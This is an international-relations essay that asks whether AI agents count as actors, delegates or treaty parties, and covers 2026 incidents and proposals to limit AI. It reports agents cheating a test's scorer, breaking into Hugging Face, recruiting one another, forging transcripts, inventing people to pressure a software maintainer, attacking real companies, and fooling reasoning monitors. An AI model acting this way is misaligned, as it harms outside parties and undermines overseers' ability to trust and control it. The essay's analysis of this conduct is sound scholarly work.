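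Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they expected it to help the group. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on their shared message board quickly took part.

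The agents also organized themselves. The agent that had started the board handed its work to another with the same task and a larger computing budget, which then assigned jobs to the rest. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls this arrangement a sprawling hierarchy. The description is a little strong, since METR estimates that this coordinator sent only about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. But in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator.

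METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, had three investigators at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its own cybersecurity exercises had acted against real people and organizations that had no part in it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. Agents took 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs.

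In the worst case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, but nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

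In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted records. Another tested at length whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that they were a replica of the internet, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

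Such behavior seems to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of what its models wrote and did, and found no other case as serious. These incidents all happened in tests of hacking ability with some safeguards off, so they are poor evidence of how often agents would do similar things in ordinary use.

### The agents and the 1971 definition

Nye and Keohane's test for a significant actor requires some autonomy, substantial resources and political relationships across state lines. To apply it to AI, a theorist first has to decide whether the candidate is a model, a single agent or a group of agents. A model is a set of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it. A single agent is one run of a model and usually does not last long; the runs in Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours. The group of agents at OpenAI is a better candidate because it had a division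 of labor, a coordinator, and agreed signals for claiming, pausing or vetoing work on shared tools.

This group had some autonomy. OpenAI wanted isolated agents to attempt the tasks it had set, but the agents jointly attacked another company. OpenAI did give them the aim of passing the test, but that does not disqualify them as actors. Governments wrote the UN refugee agency's mission, and scholars still treat the agency as an actor.

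However, the agents had no policy beyond the test. Unlike an oil company, which decides which countries to enter and which governments to court, they were deciding how to get a passing score. In a June progress report, before these incidents, METR (2026) found that agents routinely deceived or overreached to complete hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

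The agents' resources are harder to judge because the agents owned none of them. They ran on OpenAI's computers and used passwords that other people had left exposed. Nye and Keohane's definition of an actor requires control of resources, not ownership, and for a few days the agents controlled a lot of computing power. The investigators spent about $400,000 in computing credits to analyze the records. But the agents could not save this computing power for later or sell it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 needed a phone number and tried but failed to find the money to pay for one.

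The attack on Hugging Face was large, but it was not politics in Nye and Keohane's sense. The agents were trying to get information from the company's computers, not to change what anyone there did. The smaller AISI case fits the definition better, because the agent used invented people, a symbolic resource, to induce a real person to accept code that he or she would otherwise have rejected. A salesman's pitch also fits, so theorists have to rely on the other conditions to exclude trivial cases.

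The AISI case also crossed a border more clearly than the July attack did. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, so the July attack was largely domestic, like IBM's sales in Des Moines. In the AISI case, a British government body was running an American company's model, which acted on GitHub, an American platform.

The word "consciously" looks like the hardest condition. If it requires an actor to have experiences, nobody can currently say whether an AI agent qualifies. But Nye and Keohane needed the word only to exclude unintended influence, and for that purpose it is enough that an agent chose an action because it expected the action to change someone's behavior. The invented people in the AISI case are hard to explain without such an expectation.

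It is less clear whether the agent believed the maintainer was a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that the targets were part of the exercise therefore does not explain its conduct very well. Historians who use politicians' memoirs similarly have to compare the stated reasons with what the politician did.

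None of these cases meets the whole definition. The group at OpenAI had some autonomy and a lot of computing power but hardly engaged in politics, and the agent at AISI attempted something like politics but had few resources.

### Agents as delegates

Delegation theory sets a lower bar for actors, since a delegate needs only a revocable grant of authority. AI agents meet it, because an operator gives an agent a task and can end the run at any time. In the theory's terms, the attack on Hugging Face was slack, meaning independent action that the principal, here OpenAI, did not want. An AI agent often has two principals, because one organization trains the model and another sets the task. In the AISI case these were Anthropic and AISI, and AISI had switched off some of Anthropic's controls.

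The theory's account of hidden information carries over well. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed one of its four incidents. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model described its surroundings as simulated and the monitors therefore treated its actions as harmless. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behavior reliably.

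Monitoring an AI agent is in one respect easier than monitoring an international organization such as the IMF, because the principal can read the agent's reasoning, go back to any point in the run, change the evidence and see what a copy does next. Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.7, the model that had attacked a real company. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. With Mythos 5, clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it.

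These experiments suggest that the instructions in a contract can still restrain an AI agent, depending on how its developer trained it. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. A contract also rewards the delegate for performing well, with pay, a budget or a longer term in office. An AI agent keeps nothing when its run ends, so a principal has little to offer it.

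Sanctions have the same problem. Suppose an official gains 10 by disobeying and loses 50 if his principal finds out. He does better to obey once the chance of detection is above 10/50, or 20 percent. An agent that has already failed its task, or is about to run out of computing time, has nothing to lose, so even certain detection will not deter it. Some of the agents at OpenAI used this to recruit others with little budget left, persuading them to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had no score left to lose.

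The agents did care about their score, and the threat of losing it made them hide what they did. They thought the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, although OpenAI had set up no such check. Many therefore looked for ways to falsify the transcripts, and METR found false entries, mostly small trials, in about 7 percent of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But human supervisors rely on the same transcripts, so a forgery meant for the scorer could mislead them too.

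If punishment does not deter, monitoring is useful mainly for stopping an agent in time. AISI ended all its runs within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unauthorized actions had begun on 25 July. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

Training gives developers a better substitute for sanctions, though it is closer to what delegation theorists call screening. A government has to search for a more cooperative official, while a developer can try to make the model it wants. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the improvement may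 not carry over fully to real cases.

Using delegates to restrain one another looks less promising. OpenAI's agents were separate delegates with their own tasks, but most of them helped one another cheat once they could communicate.

### Copies and the costs of secrecy

The agents at OpenAI did not have al-Qaeda's difficulty trusting strangers. More than 50 joined the message board within a few hours of the first message. Most of the activity came from copies of one unreleased model, and Greenblatt attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers".

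This does not prove that copies trust one another because they are copies. The agents with impossible tasks also shared the goal of fooling the scorer, and none of them risked prison. Agents working for rival companies or governments might cooperate much less, even if they ran on the same model.

The board also gave the agents an all-channel network, in which every member can communicate with every other. Arquilla and Ronfeldt had described this form, and al-Qaeda largely lacked it. A group of 1,200 has 719,400 possible links between pairs of members, and a shared board provides all of them. The board also let the agents learn as a group, which covert networks usually do badly, because a discovery stayed there after the agent that made it had stopped running. Something similar happened on a small scale at AISI, where later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

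METR judged that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. But the agents sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict over shared tools, and by 13 July they had found no general way to fool the scorer.

The agents avoided the usual drawbacks of secrecy mainly because nobody stopped them in time. Their messages were on a system that OpenAI ran, and investigators later obtained more than 70,000 messages and files. If a company watched such channels closely, its agents would face the trade-off that Shapiro described for terrorist leaders, since every message would improve coordination but also raise the chance of being shut down. An investigator could also easily join a group that admits any newcomer.

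The agents depended on territory even more than al-Qaeda did. Al-Qaeda survived the loss of Afghanistan by dispersing, but these agents existed only while OpenAI's computers ran them. Many runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack faded. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day.

Agents could reduce this dependence by copying their model's weights to computers in several countries, though this does not seem to have happened in these incidents. Each computer would still be on some state's territory and use electricity there, and its owner would be subject to that state's courts. A government could still shelter such agents, as the Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda. Owning the computers does not guarantee control of them. METR notes that agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems, and that this continued after 13 July.

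### What would meet Waltz's threshold

Waltz would have stopped treating states as central only if other actors came to rival the great powers. AI systems have no population, which was one of his measures of power, but a realist could reasonably accept that they had met the threshold if observers saw all of the following:

- AI systems keep running for years although the great powers are trying to shut them down.
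- They obtain their own electricity and replacement chips, and earn enough to pay for them, without a developer or government behind them.
- They can defeat or deter a great power's armed forces, perhaps by disabling its weapons and communications.
- Great powers arm and form alliances against them as they would against one another.

The last condition would be the most significant, because Waltz's theory is meant to explain balancing. The incidents of 2026 fell far short of this. In the AISI case, one software maintainer stopped the worst action by refusing to accept some code. Models improve quickly, so the gap could shrink, but a more capable agent that still depended on a company's computers would not meet even the first condition.

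Waltz's threshold would also miss a change in who makes a state's decisions. Suppose a great power let AI systems plan its budget, run its intelligence services and direct its forces, until its leaders could no longer judge or overrule the systems' recommendations. Waltz would still count one great power with the same army and economy. Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues worry more about this possibility than about a rival to the state. Bull's test would come closer to detecting such a change, because he asked how much authority states had lost overall.

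### Are the agents only tools?

A skeptic can explain the incidents without treating the agents as actors. People set the tasks and created the conditions. OpenAI gave agents tasks that could not be done, AISI left internet access on, and a misconfiguration connected Anthropic's exercises to the outside world. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It found no coordination between the agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. Afterwards everyone dealt with the organizations that had run the agents. California sued OpenAI, and AISI contacted GitHub and the other affected parties. Similarly, if a dam burst and flooded a neighboring country, scholars would explain the resulting quarrel by studying the two governments and perhaps the company that built the dam, without treating the dam as an actor.

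Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* explains that AI agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state, but that states arguably have a duty of care when they let others develop and deploy agents on their territory. On this reading, international law also treats an agent as a hazard that states should control, like pollution that drifts across a border.

The skeptic is right about responsibility, but responsibility does not settle what explains an event. The law often makes employers pay for harm their employees do at work, but that does not make the employees tools. By Nye and Keohane's test, theorists can leave an actor out only if they can predict the outcome from what governments want and can do. Someone who knew that and OpenAI's policies in early July would still have predicted isolated agents and no attack on Hugging Face. Agents recruited other agents, so a researcher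 has to study what they told one another to explain why about 700 joined in.

The tool explanation worked for IBM-France because the company did what Washington wanted. It works less well for agents that do what neither their developer nor their operator wants. Such agents are disobedient delegates, but they still fall far short of being actors with their own foreign policies. The skeptic's account still largely holds for Anthropic's four incidents, because each agent worked alone on the task it had been given.

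AISI is part of a British government department, and under international law states are normally responsible for the conduct of their own organs, even when officials exceed their instructions. It is unclear whether that rule covers an AI agent that a government body runs. No harm was found in the AISI case, so other governments had little reason to pursue the question.

The tool view also assumes that somebody is directing the agent. Suppose a person rents cloud computers, gives an openly released model a long task, and then dies. The agent could keep running until the account ran out of money, with nobody directing it. The model's developer could not switch it off. The cloud company could, but only after someone noticed a reason to.

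## Whether regime theory works for AI

An AI agent can run on computers in one country and do harm in another, so governments have a reason to want common rules. Regime theory explains how self-interested governments come to share rules, and it raises two separate questions about AI. The first is whether governments might form a regime about AI, as they did about trade. The second is whether AI agents might become parties to rules themselves, which would require them to make promises and have reasons to keep them. Governments could form a regime even if no agent could ever be a party to one.

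### The four parts of a regime in late 2026

Krasner defines a regime as a set of shared principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures. Of these, governments have come closest to sharing a principle, which is that people should stay in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, makes this the core of the "Manchester Compact" that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree under Britain's presidency in 2027. President Xi Jinping also called for human control when he met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

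This agreement is more limited than it sounds. Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future, which cannot be what China's leaders mean by human control. Voice of America reported that Bessent's military agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI when he spoke in Shenzhen. Krasner's principles include beliefs about what works, and the two leading AI powers disagree about whether global rules would work.

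Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that documents from bodies such as the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development repeatedly describe AI as the start of a new era, as inevitable, and as a source of both opportunities and risks. Almost any government can sign such a statement because it contains no commitments.

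Burnham's four "guardrails" are mostly norms. Under them, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. To turn these norms into rules, governments would have to decide how many hours developers get to report an incident and what experts may inspect. AISI plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

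The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries, has gone further. Its 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that, once in force, binds the states that ratify it. Those states must keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report within two years of joining on how they do so. A conference of the parties supplies a procedure. But the convention excludes national defense, does not require states to apply it to national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. It therefore covers little of what worried governments in 2026. The United States signed it under President Joe Biden, and China took no part in negotiating it.

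The UN has created procedures for discussing AI but not for making decisions about it. Just Security describes a panel of 40 experts that assesses existing research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to governments, companies and others. Under the 2025 General Assembly resolution that set them up, which excludes military AI, the panel is to write an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

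The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a narrower procedure, a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Washington could use the channel to explain that the break-in was an accident. Keohane would have valued it for that reason, since he thought regimes work largely by providing information. But a channel does not oblige either government to report anything.

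By Krasner's standard, no regime yet limits what AI developers may build. Governments share a loosely worded principle and have several forums for discussion, and some also share norms. The convention comes closest to a full regime, but it concerns human rights and leaves out one of the two countries that matter most. GATT's members, by contrast, began with specific tariff promises that each could check.

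### Why violations are hard to see

A ban on training certain AI models would be harder to verify than a trade agreement or a limit on missile silos. A government that raises a tariff has to tell its customs officers, and foreign exporters complain as soon as they pay it. Satellites can photograph both missile silos and data centers, but a data center where a company trains a forbidden model looks much like one where it answers customers' questions.

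Counting chips is not a full solution either. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that outside estimates of the computing power used to train Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better methods. Inspectors cannot see better methods from outside. AI systems also do a growing share of the research, within companies' own networks. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

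Inspectors inside a company can see much more, but the evidence they need is what the company most wants to hide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. METR had seen the redacted evidence, so its own judgment did not suffer, but a rival government would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing it.

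In the repeated game described earlier, governments needed a discount factor (the weight they give to the next round) of at least 0.8 to comply when inspectors caught one violation in four. If inspectors catch only one in twenty, the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 0.05 × 2), or about 0.95, so only governments that care almost as much about the next round as about this one would comply.

More frequent inspections help, even if each one is less likely to catch a violation. Suppose inspectors visit once a year and have a 72 percent chance of catching a violation. The governments then need an annual discount factor of at least about 0.58. Monthly visits with a 10 percent chance each give the same 72 percent over a year, but the governments then need a monthly factor of only 0.91, or about 0.32 a year. A government that cheats gains less if it expects to lose the agreement within months. This is a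 good argument for the proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to embed evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's.

The game assumes, however, that the victim can still retaliate after it discovers the violation. By then, a government that secretly built AI able to speed up AI research might be too far ahead for retaliation to work. Mearsheimer made the same objection about military agreements, and it is more serious for AI than for tariffs.

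### OpenAI and Anthropic discuss a limit

Two companies were discussing a numerical measure for limiting AI while governments were still discussing principles. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well its models predict text and proposed using this measure to set common limits. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

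The measure is perplexity. A model assigns a probability to each piece of a text before seeing it. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂, … , pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model assigns higher probabilities and has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for such limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who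 would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In Krasner's terms, they offered a principle and a norm but no rules or procedures, much as governments had.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but gave three reasons why perplexity alone would make a poor limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, sets them out:

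- Perplexity misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity than its o3 model but scored 137 on a measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
- A developer can make a model's perplexity look worse at almost no cost.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

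The second objection is the most damaging for detection. Suppose a model gives each of 100 pieces of text a probability of one in eight. Its developer then trains it to give one of them a probability of one in a billion. The model's perplexity rises from 8 to about 9.6, so it looks much weaker although it can do nearly everything it could before. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a similar example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, of a model that never uses the letter Z. They think competent auditors would notice crude tricks but might not agree on what counts as a trick.

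Larsen and his colleagues also identify a problem that grows with time. Under a limit, companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and a company that broke the limit could apply them all at once. In the repeated game, this raises the reward for cheating. If the reward rises from 5 to 9 while inspectors still catch one violation in four, the threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.92. An agreement could therefore hold for a year and then collapse, even if nobody's patience had changed. Larsen and his colleagues still favor the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they think a flawed standard is easier to improve than no standard.

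Who gains from a limit also depends on whether it is a ceiling or a delay. Suppose one developer is at level 10 and another at level 8, and each advances one level a month. If both must stop at 12, the leader arrives after two months, the follower after four, and the lead disappears. If both instead wait six months before continuing, the leader stays two levels ahead. Leaders should therefore prefer delays, and followers should prefer ceilings. The same applies to countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei repeats his proposal that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. That would protect the American lead, which makes the bargain less attractive to Beijing. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations just after the Shenzhen summit.

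### Why companies cannot simply agree

Governments may legally agree to limit what they do, but competing companies usually may not, because antitrust law treats an agreement to hold back products as a way of cheating customers. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for talks on safety, while Altman had argued that safety work did not have to wait for one.

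*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators tried to create an antitrust exemption by law. In a survey that the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their opposition is reasonable, since companies could use safety as a reason to keep out new competitors.

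The dispute may help explain why the companies have acted separately. Kaplan says companies could use Pachocki's idea "individually", each adopting the same limits. That is probably legally safer than a contract, but it leaves the companies with no obligations to each other. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. One would expect this difference in the repeated game, where a player that holds back alone loses while its rivals gain.

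In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while it asks for limits. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) says Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside the company. Still, a company that wanted only to look responsible would have little reason to ask for a law stricter than its own policy, unless it expected the law to fail or to hurt its rivals more.

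Private accounting standards succeeded because governments wrote them into national law. AI developers are at an earlier stage and still disagree about which measure to use. They have contributed data and technical criticism that no government could have produced, but they cannot bind one another to a limit without government help.

### Strange's objections again

One of Strange's objections to regime theory, that it is imprecise, applies directly to the talks on AI. The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but they can share the term without agreeing which systems it covers.

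Her objection that the theory is too static is even more relevant. A limit on perplexity covers one stage of training, and companies could shift their effort to another stage as soon as it took effect. Keohane would reply that governments can renegotiate, but they would need a procedure that keeps up with changes in the technology, and no current arrangement has one.

Strange also warned that scholars who study agreements let governments choose what they study. The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the Council of Europe's convention all leave out military AI, so someone who studied only these three would miss the uses that governments are least willing to discuss. Natorski adds that only a few states are active in the most important talks. Countries that mainly want access to AI may find that others have negotiated only about how to control it. This resembles Strange's complaint that order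 crowded out justice.

The charge of state-centrism fits less well. Two days before he announced his plan, Burnham asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what governments should do. However, Natorski finds that states still decide the agenda, the final text and how to carry it out. The subject also does not look like an American fad, since Britain, China and the UN have all taken it up, although American companies have written the most detailed proposals.

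### Could an AI agent be a party?

An agent can break a rule without being a party to it, just as a ship can violate a treaty that only governments signed. A party must be able to make a promise, and to keep it because breaking it would be worse for the party. States meet these conditions almost automatically, but it is doubtful that an AI system does when its developer can copy, alter or retire it.

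Lasting identity is the first condition that AI systems fail to meet. If a developer runs a thousand copies of a model and one of them breaks an agreement, it is unclear whether the other 999 have broken it too. If the developer then retrains the model, it is also unclear whether the new version is bound by the agreement. States face a milder form of this problem when one replaces another, but this happens far less often than retraining, which can occur every few months.

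The prospect of retirement also gives an agent less reason to cooperate. Suppose an agent gives the next round 95 percent of the weight it gives this one, but has a 50 percent chance of still existing by then. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48. Cooperation requires 0.5 when detection is certain, so the agent would cheat even if it were sure to be caught.

If an AI agent cares about its goals more than its own survival, it might keep its promises to protect the reputation of a successor with the same goals. A government that expects to lose the next election may keep its promises for a similar reason. But retraining can change an agent's goals, and an agent that expects this has little reason to protect its successor's reputation.

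A single run of a model does not interact repeatedly with the same partners, but the model as a whole may. A company that deals with thousands of runs of the same model can remember how they behaved, even if the runs remember nothing. This could make cooperation easier. If 50 copies all cheat and each has a 5 percent chance of being caught, the chance that at least one is caught is about 92 percent. If others then stop dealing with all 50, the threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.52. However, this calculation assumes that the copies act alike, and the runs of Mythos 5 in the AISI exercise did not.

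Only the developer can directly see the records of what an AI agent did. A foreign government that made an agreement with one of OpenAI's agents would depend on OpenAI to show it those records. Even the developer may misread them, as the forged transcripts in the July attack showed.

The last condition is that the actor has something to lose. AI agents don't meet it because an agent keeps nothing when its run ends, which is also why sanctions on agents fail.

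### Restoring the conditions by design

Companies once lacked most of these qualities too. A group of merchants could dissolve and leave its debts unpaid. Governments solved this by creating corporations, which have a registered name, hold property, and keep their obligations even after every manager has changed. The law could perhaps give an AI agent a lasting identity in the same way.

A registry could record a digital fingerprint of each model's weights, which would change if anyone altered the weights. A rule of succession could make each new version responsible for its predecessor's promises. Other parties could receive copies of the agent's records as it worked, so they would not depend on the developer to provide them. A third party could hold a deposit that the agent would forfeit if it broke the agreement.

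The deposit is the most useful of these because it works even in the last round, when no future cooperation is at stake. In the game, cheating gains 2. If inspectors catch one violation in four, a deposit of 8 makes the expected loss equal to the gain, since 0.25 × 8 = 2. If they catch one in twenty, the deposit has to be 40.

Whether the deposit would work depends on who minds losing the money. If the owner pays, the owner has a reason to supervise the agent and is the real party. The deposit would restrain the agent itself only if the agent's developer trained it to value the deposit reliably. AISI's leaders wrote in a November 2026 letter to Burnham, quoted by Faisal, that there is no known method for making a model consistently act as its developer intends.

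A registry also covers only agents whose operators register them. People could still run agents on openly released models without registering them, unless cloud companies refused to host unregistered agents.

A deeper problem is that relying on agents' promises would conflict with the one principle that governments nearly share, Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control. An agent's promise is worth little if its developer can retrain it the next day, so making the promise credible would mean restricting the developer's right to alter or retire the agent. An agent with property and a future would also have more reason to resist being shut down. A government that accepts Burnham's principle could hardly protect an agent from being altered or retired. It could instead place the duties on the company that runs the agent, which already has a registered name, assets and a reason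 to plan for the future.
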